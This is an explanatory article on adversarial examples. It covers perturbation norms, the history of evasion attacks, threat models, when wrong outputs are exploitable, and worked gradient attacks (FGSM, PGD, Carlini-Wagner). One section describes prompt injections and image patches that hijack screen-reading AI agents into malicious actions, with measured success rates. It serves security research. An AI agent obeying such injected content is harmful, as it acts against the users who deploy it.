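# Adversarial examples as exploitable inputs: how attackers find inputs that produce chosen wrong outputs, and when those inputs are useful to them

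## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known ones are photographs. Lecture notes from MIT show a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner because of added noise too faint for a person to notice. Other kinds of input can also be adversarial examples, such as a spam message that the sender pads with harmless words until the filter lets it through.

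The term "adversarial example" has a narrow sense and a broad one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the narrow sense, which involves "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of ordinary examples. A perturbation is the change that somebody adds to an ordinary input. Justin Gilmer and colleagues later argued for the broad sense, in which the change need not be small. Most of the mathematics concerns the narrow sense and requires only a few ideas from machine learning.

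### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It combines these numbers with its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and produces one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

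Take a picture of only three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), and a classifier that knows two classes, cat and dog. Suppose its scores are

cat = 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 2.9

dog = x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ = 2.5

Softmax gives cat about 60% and dog about 40%, so the label is "cat". A real network has many layers and at least thousands of parameters, often billions, but it also produces scores, then probabilities, then a label. A picture at 60% and a picture at 99% both get the label "cat", but an attacker who can see the scores knows which picture's label is closer to changing.

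A loss function measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. For the three-pixel cat, the loss is about 0.51. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss small across a large set of labelled examples.

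Attackers can do that search with the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each number that can change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. During training, the numbers that change are the parameters, and the training program adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one slope per pixel. For the toy picture it is roughly (−1.2, +0.8, −0.4), so the loss goes up if the first pixel gets darker, the second lighter and the third darker, and the first pixel has the largest effect. Most attacks by someone who has the model's parameters follow this gradient in some way.

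### How large is a change?

To call a perturbation small, one needs a way to measure it. Three measures dominate the literature, all of them from the family that mathematicians call Lp norms:

- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all, by however much.

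In the toy picture, the "cat" score is 0.4 higher than the "dog" score. Each perturbation in the table below leaves the "cat" score 0.02 lower than the "dog" score, so the label changes to "dog".

| Change to pixels 1, 2 and 3 | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07, +0.07, −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.121 | 3 |
| −0.09, +0.06, −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.112 | 3 |
| −0.14, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it. L∞ favours moving every pixel by the same amount, L2 favours moving each pixel in proportion to its slope, and L0 favours changing only the pixel that affects the output most. On a photograph, a perturbation with a small L∞ norm looks like a faint haze over the entire picture, whereas one with a small L0 norm can be a handful of glaring dots.

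None of the three norms matches human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner use all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and state that no distance measure matches perceived similarity perfectly. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change almost every value in it, yet a person sees the same photograph. Researchers still use the norms because they are easy to compute and allow attacks to be compared on equal terms. They usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Most often it limits how much the value of any one pixel can change.

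### The formal problem

With a measure of size in hand, the search for an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey whose journal version dates from 2019, write it like this:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = l′, f(x) = l, l ≠ l′ and x′ ∈ [0, 1]

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and f is the classifier, which returns a label. The double bars stand for whichever norm the attacker has chosen. The conditions require that the classifier give the original the label l and the altered version a different label l′, and that the altered version still be a valid input. The last condition limits how far the attacker can change each pixel. No pixel can be darker than black, so the first pixel of the toy picture, which starts at 0.2, can decrease by at most 0.2.

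The formula does not include human judgment of what the input shows. Enough changes to a picture of a cat would turn it into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The formula relies on the assumption that if the distance is small enough, a person would still see a cat. This assumption is safe for faint noise on photographs, but not for computer programs, because altering a single byte can stop a program from running.

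The problem is simple enough to solve on paper for the toy classifier. Attackers usually can't solve it exactly for a deep network, because the loss is non-convex and can have many local minima, so they use approximations.

Biggio and Roli, two early contributors to the field, argue in their history of it, *Wild Patterns* (2017), that the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The smallest change that works moves the input barely across the boundary between two classes. In the toy case, it leaves dog at 50.5% against 49.5%, and a slight adjustment to the classifier would undo it. A sensible attacker instead uses all the change his limit allows to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the toy picture reaches 55% for dog.

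Biggio and Roli therefore recommend that anyone testing a classifier plot its accuracy against a growing budget, instead of reporting the smallest change that causes an error. That smallest change still shows how sensitive a model is. Their argument seems right for judging security, and later work mostly fixes a budget and measures how often the attack succeeds within it.

### Where the idea came from

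*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first formal treatment, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to a message has a cost to the adversary, who earns a fixed gain when a spam message gets through. He looks for the lowest-cost change that flips the label and makes it only if the cost is less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter his emails so much that they stop selling his product.

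They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up the evidence from each word separately. It missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when he could only swap words for synonyms. A second filter, which took the adversary's best strategy into account, missed only 93 under the word-adding attack. Both results depend on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods exactly.

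Naive Bayes is in effect a linear classifier, because each word moves the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. An attacker can therefore easily see which words to add, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be much harder to evade. In a 2013 paper quoted by Biggio and Roli, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They guessed that the detector's complicated internal transformation was protecting it. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure revealed little about what a better attack could do.

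*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013 with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors, describes a better attack that uses the gradient to choose the changes. The detectors it targets compute a single score for each file and classify the file as malicious unless the score is negative. The attack starts from a malicious file and moves step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, up to a set number of changes. It only adds content, because deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

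Neural networks at first looked harder to attack, because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. The researchers got around this by adding a term that pulled the file towards the features of known legitimate files. They also altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7", although it only weakly resembled one.

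Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon and gave it its name while studying what image networks had learned, rather than malware. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected this change to visibly alter the object or its background, but found changes that people could hardly see.

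AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified every altered image in one set as an ostrich, though the typical pixel had changed by only about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, because the search continued until every image was misclassified. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Evidently the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never changes an image in a direction where a small change would cause an error.

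Research on adversarial examples began both in security, where researchers started with an opponent who wants something, and in deep learning, where they started with a puzzle about how networks behave. The emphasis on tiny, invisible changes comes from the deep-learning work.

### Sorting attacks by threat model

A threat model specifies what attackers want and know, what they may change, and what resources they may use. Yuan and colleagues limit theirs to attacks at test time, when training is over and the attacker controls only the input. This excludes poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. They classify these test-time attacks along four axes.

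One way to classify adversarial examples is by the kind of error they cause. In malware detection, a virus that the detector labels harmless is a false negative, and a harmless program that it labels a virus is a false positive. The terms are harder to apply to pictures, because a cat labelled "dog" is both a false negative for "cat" and a false positive for "dog". Yuan and colleagues call a picture a false negative if a person can recognise it but the network cannot. Their false positives are pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network assigns to some class with great confidence, 99.6% or more in one set of examples.

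Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim model, which is the model under attack. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as any customer of an online image-recognition service does. Black-box attacks can still work, partly because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they succeed on models other than the one they were built on. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker always knows something, if only what the system is for and roughly what kind of input it examines. Without that knowledge, an attacker might try to hide a virus by inserting code that never runs, which would fail against a detector that monitors what programs do.

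Attacks differ in specificity. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. For example, a person who wants a face recognition system to identify them as a specific authorised employee needs a targeted attack, but a person who only wants to avoid recognition can use an untargeted one. Untargeted attacks are easier because more outcomes count as success. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one possible wrong output. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" to mean an attack aimed at particular users or samples, so the word may have a different meaning in older papers.

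Finally, attacks differ in the number of steps they take. A one-step attack computes the perturbation once, while an iterative attack keeps refining it. Iteration usually gives better results but takes more computation and, if the attacker is learning from the victim model's outputs, more queries. The time available can also determine the choice. Researchers who attacked Atari-playing programs, for example, used one-step methods because they had to perturb the screen image while the game was running.

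The survey's main table also shows where early research effort went. Of the 18 attack papers that Yuan and colleagues sort, 17 describe attacks that produce false negatives, and only four describe attacks that work with black-box access. The survey covers only papers from before November 2017, although the journal version is dated 2019, and it deals mainly with image classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a better reference for current terminology. It calls attacks at test time "evasion", the term security researchers use.

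The four axes leave out the attacker's gain, which Dalvi and colleagues made central in 2004. A white-box, targeted, iterative attack that produces a false negative can still be useless to the attacker, because the wrong label does not benefit them or because the altered input no longer does what they need it to do.

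## When can an attacker use a wrong output?

A wrong output helps an attacker only if they can get the input to the model and the mistake leads to something they want. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences ignore this. They use the broad definition of an adversarial example and write that "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". On this view, the size of the change matters only when the attacker's situation makes it matter.

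### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues call the set of inputs available to an attacker the action space. It depends on whether the attacker chooses the starting input or is given one, and on what the finished input must still look like or do. They distinguish five action spaces. In the table below, the payload is the content or function an input must keep for the attack to be useful.

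| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person could detect | None found in 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
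| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that match past the copyright filter while keeping it watchable. His viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use such tricks. Someone trying to get a compromising picture of a person past a social network's filter faces a similar constraint, because the victim must stay recognisable.

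With a voice assistant, whether disguising a command helps the attacker depends on who is home and how the assistant responds. Suppose an attacker hides a command to unlock the front door in a television advertisement. If somebody is home, the advertisement needs to sound innocent, but the disguise is pointless if the assistant then announces that it is unlocking the door. If the house is empty, the attacker can use any sound that triggers the command.

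A newer case involves software agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), patches hidden in a desktop background and in a social media post trigger malicious actions by the agent. Users have no original to compare these pictures with, so the pictures only have to look ordinary, but even that can be difficult. *SCOOTER* (2025), which draws on more than 30,000 ratings by crowd workers, reports that people easily tell authentic images from those produced by "unrestricted" attacks, which earlier papers had called imperceptible. An attack that leaves visible traces can still work if nobody is there to notice them.

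Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which the attacker needs a change that nobody can detect. Many attackers would like one, since it would let them deny the attack or repeat it for longer, but they would go ahead without it. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered a counterexample in ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, so it can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through, and it doesn't want users to notice anything. The blocker also runs on users' own computers, where the advertising network can study its parameters. By altering advertisements and other page content, Tramèr and colleagues misled seven detectors with 100% success. This is probably the best case for the strict rules, although users never see the unaltered advertisement and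 so could not spot a modest change.

### Ordinary errors and retries

An attacker who can choose any input might not need to compute anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of natural inputs. One randomly chosen input then gives the attacker a 1% chance. If he can submit n independent inputs, and each has the probability p of causing an error, the chance of at least one error is

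1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 299. A model that is 99% accurate is therefore easy to exploit if the attacker needs only one error and failed attempts carry no penalty. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

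The formula assumes the tries are independent, which is often false. If a model makes all its mistakes on night-time photographs, an attacker who has only daytime ones can retry for ever without success. Two recent measurements show how far results can depart from the formula. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several options, by adding sentences meant to steer it towards a wrong option. They calculated how often an attacker would succeed by using the best of several sentences on each text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar test by the security firm Gray Swan using prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a language model reads.

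| Model | Tries | Success predicted from one try | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, a fine-tuned version | 1 | | 23.2% |
| | 10 | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| | 34 | over 99.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Retries helped a great deal in both tests, but less than the formula predicts, probably because almost no attack works on some inputs or tasks. If any added sentence produces the wrong output for one text and none does for another, the average success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after a hundred. Retries also can't help when there is no weakness to find. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack's success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and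 78.6% after 200.

The consequences of failed attempts also matter. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe tests of deployed systems with millions of users. Even with full access to the software and the models, the testers seldom succeeded on their first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several wrong inputs. With a 1% error rate, a limit of five tries reduces the attacker's chance of success to about 5%, compared with 63% for 100 tries.

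In a separate subsection of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He thought security usually depends on whether attackers can find errors easily, whether many models share them and whether they are repeatable, rather than on how many errors a model makes. A simple gradient attack, for example, leads to an extremely small set of inputs but finds an error there nearly every time.

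Both views seem right, for different attackers. The phone thief can use any error he happens to find. The advertising network has one advertisement, and if the blocker recognises it, the blocker's mistakes on other pictures don't help. The network needs a way to make the blocker misclassify that particular advertisement, which the computed attacks provide.

### Any error or a chosen one

The p in the formula should be the probability of a useful error, which can be much lower than the overall error rate. The boxing pirate can use any output except "this is the match", so an untargeted attack is enough for him. The burglar attacking the voice assistant needs the specific command that unlocks the door, and other errors, such as playing music, don't help him.

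An attacker who needs a particular wrong output has a strong reason to compute an attack instead of waiting for a chance error. If a classifier with 1,000 classes errs on 1% of inputs, and its errors are spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, the chance of getting one particular wrong label is about 1 in 100,000 per input. A hundred tries would give the attacker a 0.1% chance of getting that label, and a 50% chance would take about 69,000 tries. Real errors cluster among similar classes, so some labels are much easier to get than this and others are harder.

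Often only one type of error is useful to an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about false negatives, meaning malware classified as benign. In other cases, attackers can benefit from false positives. Tramèr and colleagues show how a Facebook user could post an image that makes an ad-blocker mistake another user's post for an advertisement and hide it.

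### Conditions for exploitability

There is no standard test for whether an adversarial example is exploitable. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), which examines attacks on image classifiers, notes that a systematic framework for defining attack realism "remains absent". The five conditions below are a synthesis, mostly of points in Gilmer and colleagues and Evtimov and colleagues, and not an established checklist:

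1. The attacker can deliver the input to the model.
2. The payload survives the changes.
3. The attacker can predict the wrong output, or can retry until it occurs.
4. The wrong output triggers something the attacker wants.
5. No cheaper route leads to the same result.

In most experiments, the researcher feeds the altered file straight into the model, so it's easy to overlook how an attacker would deliver it. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers of many real systems can't set pixel values directly and have to place an object in front of a camera or project an image. Even an uploaded file may change before it reaches the model. For example, JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller, can erase a faint perturbation.

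The fourth condition fails more often than attack success rates suggest. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed altered images on web pages that computer-operating agents visited, and followed 600 cases from the model's output to its effect. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer happened in only 20.3%. Measuring only the model's output would have given a success rate about four times as high.

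People can also undo an error. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a cheque that a bank's classifier misreads as a larger sum. A teller who looks at the image will see the discrepancy and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery may serve the fraudster better.

Researchers rarely examine the fifth condition. *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018) found that almost none of the papers it surveyed considered the economics of adversarial examples compared with other attacks. For instance, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could compute an alteration to the licence plate that makes the camera's software misread it, but a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. Mud or a retractable cover would hide the plate from both the software and the reviewer.

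An attack on a stop sign meets some of these conditions. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to ignore the sign can walk up to it and put stickers on it. But the attacker seldom knows which model the next car uses, and can't easily test the attack beforehand. The misreading also has to cause a crash, but carmakers already have to build cars that cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up. The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. An altered sign does have some advantage, since it might go unnoticed for longer. It is less clear who would profit, and Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

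Which wrong outputs help an attacker get through a face-recognition gate depends on the gate's rule. If the gate keeps out people on a blacklist, a banned person only has to avoid matching anyone on the list. If it admits only enrolled employees, an intruder has to match any one of them, which is easier when the list is longer. Suppose the system mistakes a stranger for a given employee once in 10,000 comparisons. With 500 employees, and treating the comparisons as independent, a stranger matches at least one employee about 5% of the time. If ten strangers try, the chance that at least one gets in is about 39%.

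A guard makes this much harder. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to a pair of glasses that fools only the camera, because the disguise also fools the guard. All five conditions could hold at an unattended gate that allows unlimited attempts.

Spam meets the conditions most easily. Anyone can send an email, and the spammer can rewrite everything except the offer and the link. He doesn't need to know in advance which version will work, because if 1% of a million messages get through, 10,000 people receive the advertisement, which is all he needs. The fifth condition affects only his choice of method. Spammers have long misspelled the words that filters look for, which takes less work than computing a gradient.

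### Counting successes

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the researchers counted. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. If every wrong output counts as a success, an "attack" that changes nothing has a success rate of 20%. If a real attack makes the model misclassify 300 of the 800 and leaves the other 200 wrong, the rate rises to 50%, but the attack caused errors on only 37.5% of the images that the model had classified correctly.

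The second figure is the better measure of the attack because it leaves out errors the model would have made anyway. Khan and P count this way. The released version of Laya gets only 74.7% of their items right without any attack, so the other method would have counted about a quarter of the items as successful attacks before the attacker changed anything.

Papers differ in how they choose test images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives different figures for one defence than the defence's original paper does. The original evaluation used only images that every model in a fixed group classified correctly, whereas the later one used 1,000 images picked at random.

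The rule hides the ordinary errors that a test set attack exploits, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy without an attack as well. The rule can also make a defence look better than it is, because if the defence makes a model fail on more ordinary inputs, those inputs drop out of the count. Khan and P avoid this by testing a defended system on the items that the undefended version gets right.

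The correct answer must also stay the same after the change. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Some of these attacks changed what people saw. Both the model and human observers overwhelmingly classified one altered picture of a house as a road. It is hard to call the model's answer wrong, even though the attack would count as successful on benchmarks.

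### Is research on small perturbations security research?

Most papers on defences assume that the attacker receives a random image, may change it by no more than a fixed budget ε, and wins if the model mislabels the result. Gilmer and colleagues count well over fifty papers that use these rules, and argue that the rules don't describe any realistic attacker. An attacker who can submit an altered image can usually also make visible changes or start from a different image.

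Researchers tested the best defence then available on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they let the attacker change background pixels freely as long as the digit stayed legible, the defended model classified none of these images correctly. Drawing randomly oriented lines across the digits also caused errors, with a median of six queries to find one. The defence's designers had never promised protection against such changes, but an attacker who only has to keep a picture recognisable would have no reason to stay within the limits they assumed.

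Defences of this kind often cause more errors on ordinary inputs. If all errors are equally bad, a defence that loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones helps overall only when attackers supply more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the inputs. For one defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the threshold was 7.1%. In many systems the share of attacked inputs is probably far lower, though a single successful attack may do more damage than many ordinary errors.

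After testing deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues agreed with the criticism because they found that simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. The criticism has continued since, and *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that work on proving models robust may even harm security.

Defenders of the research reply that it measures worst-case behaviour, which is worth knowing even if nobody attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails one time in a billion. By the same formula as for the attacker's retries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. A deliberate search for errors might find the failure. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour in the worst situations matters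 even if no attacker would try to make it crash.

Carlini and colleagues also make a security argument for studying small perturbations. They accept that robustness to these perturbations doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails the easier test will almost certainly fail the harder one. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call such robustness necessary but not sufficient, and say the problem remains largely unsolved. They value the problem partly because its rules are precise enough for researchers to measure progress.

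The argument that robustness to small perturbations is necessary is strongest when the attacker controls the digital input. He can then make small changes, and a model that can't withstand them is vulnerable. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can only put stickers on a street sign, because he can't adjust every pixel the camera records. A model could fail the small-perturbation test and still withstand everything he can do.

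## How does an attacker with full access compute one?

An attacker who has the victim model's parameters can compute the gradient and change every input value in whichever direction makes the output worse. For a linear model, a single calculation gives the best possible attack. In a deep network, the best direction changes as the input changes, so the attacker usually has to recalculate the gradient many times.

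### A linear model worked by hand

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". One picture scores 2.0, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.05.

The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so all 1,000 together lower it by 2.5. The score falls from 2.0 to −0.5, and the label becomes "dog".

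If he instead tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.05, the perturbation is exactly as large as the first one, but most of its effects cancel out. The shift in the score has a standard deviation of 0.0025 × √1,000, or about 0.08, so the score usually stays between 1.84 and 2.16. The label changes only if more than 900 of the 1,000 tosses land the right way, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10¹³⁸.

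Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that an attacker can shift a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random noise grows only with √n. In the example, the computed perturbation is about 32 times as strong as typical noise. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same calculation gives a factor of 388. Natural noise, such as grain from a camera sensor, lines up with the weights only by chance, so it rarely shifts the score as far as an attacker can.

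Training on noise doesn't help much either, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits, each with a different kind of random noise added, and then attacked them. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The example assumes that the picture's score stays at 2.0 however many inputs there are. If the score also grew in proportion to n, extra inputs would give the attacker no advantage.

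Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same attack to work, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The evidence is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from ordinary images to adversarial ones and found that the score of the new class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the network bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. Both findings could hold, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. The attack can work even if the explanation is wrong, as long as the gradient points in a useful direction.

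### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear calculation into an attack on networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct class, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The attack takes one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradient.

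For the three-pixel cat, the signs of the slopes are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the picture changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), which produces the 55% for "dog" given earlier. The sizes of the slopes don't matter because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving an unimportant pixel less doesn't let the attacker move another pixel more.

On a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits, which are essentially black on white. On small colour photographs, FGSM with ε = 0.1 made a deep network wrong 87.15% of the time, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

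An attacker who wants a particular class t reverses the sign and uses the loss for that class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The step now lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. The two formulas produce the same image when there are only two classes, but usually not when there are a thousand, because raising the loss for "cat" tends to lead to a similar class, such as another animal, and the attacker may want "airliner".

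FGSM's weakness is that it measures the slopes only once, at the original picture, and then takes a step as long as the budget allows. The slopes may have changed by the end of that step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared one step with ten on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. With a budget of 16/255, one step fooled the network on 49.2% of images. Ten steps of a tenth the size, with the slopes measured again before each step, fooled it on 99.6%.

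### Many small steps

The iterated attack is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), although an untargeted attacker is climbing the loss and not descending it. Its formula is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the picture back within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget.
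2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit, and do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope then reverses because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.52. FGSM would have moved it to 0.53 and left it there. When the budget is an L2 distance, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

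To target a chosen class t, the attacker again subtracts the gradient of the loss for t. Other additions, such as momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, mostly help the adversarial example transfer to other models.

Random starts help because the loss can have many local maxima, points where every small change makes the loss lower. A single run of PGD may end at one that isn't the highest, so the attacker can run it from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their final losses were very similar and none was exceptionally high.

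They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model that withstood PGD would withstand the others too. They trained networks on PGD's own adversarial examples and attacked them with increasing effort. The table gives the share of test images that the networks still classified correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

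| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% | not reported |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network only with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained without adversarial examples from 99.2% to 6.4%.

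### Size against misclassification

PGD fixes the budget and makes the output as wrong as possible. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen class. In its L2 version, it searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

with f(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is a penalty for not yet reaching class t, computed from the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the first term. κ (kappa) is the lead the attacker wants t to have over every other class.

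The three-pixel cat shows the trade-off. It scores 2.9 for cat and 2.5 for dog, so with κ = 0 the penalty starts at 0.4. If c = 0.03, the best solution closes only 0.21 of that gap, because closing more would increase the size term by more than it reduced the weighted penalty. The model therefore still classifies the picture as a cat. Once c reaches about 0.057, the solution is (−0.086, +0.057, −0.029), which makes the two scores equal, and any larger c gives the same answer. Its L2 size is 0.107, the smallest that closes the gap.

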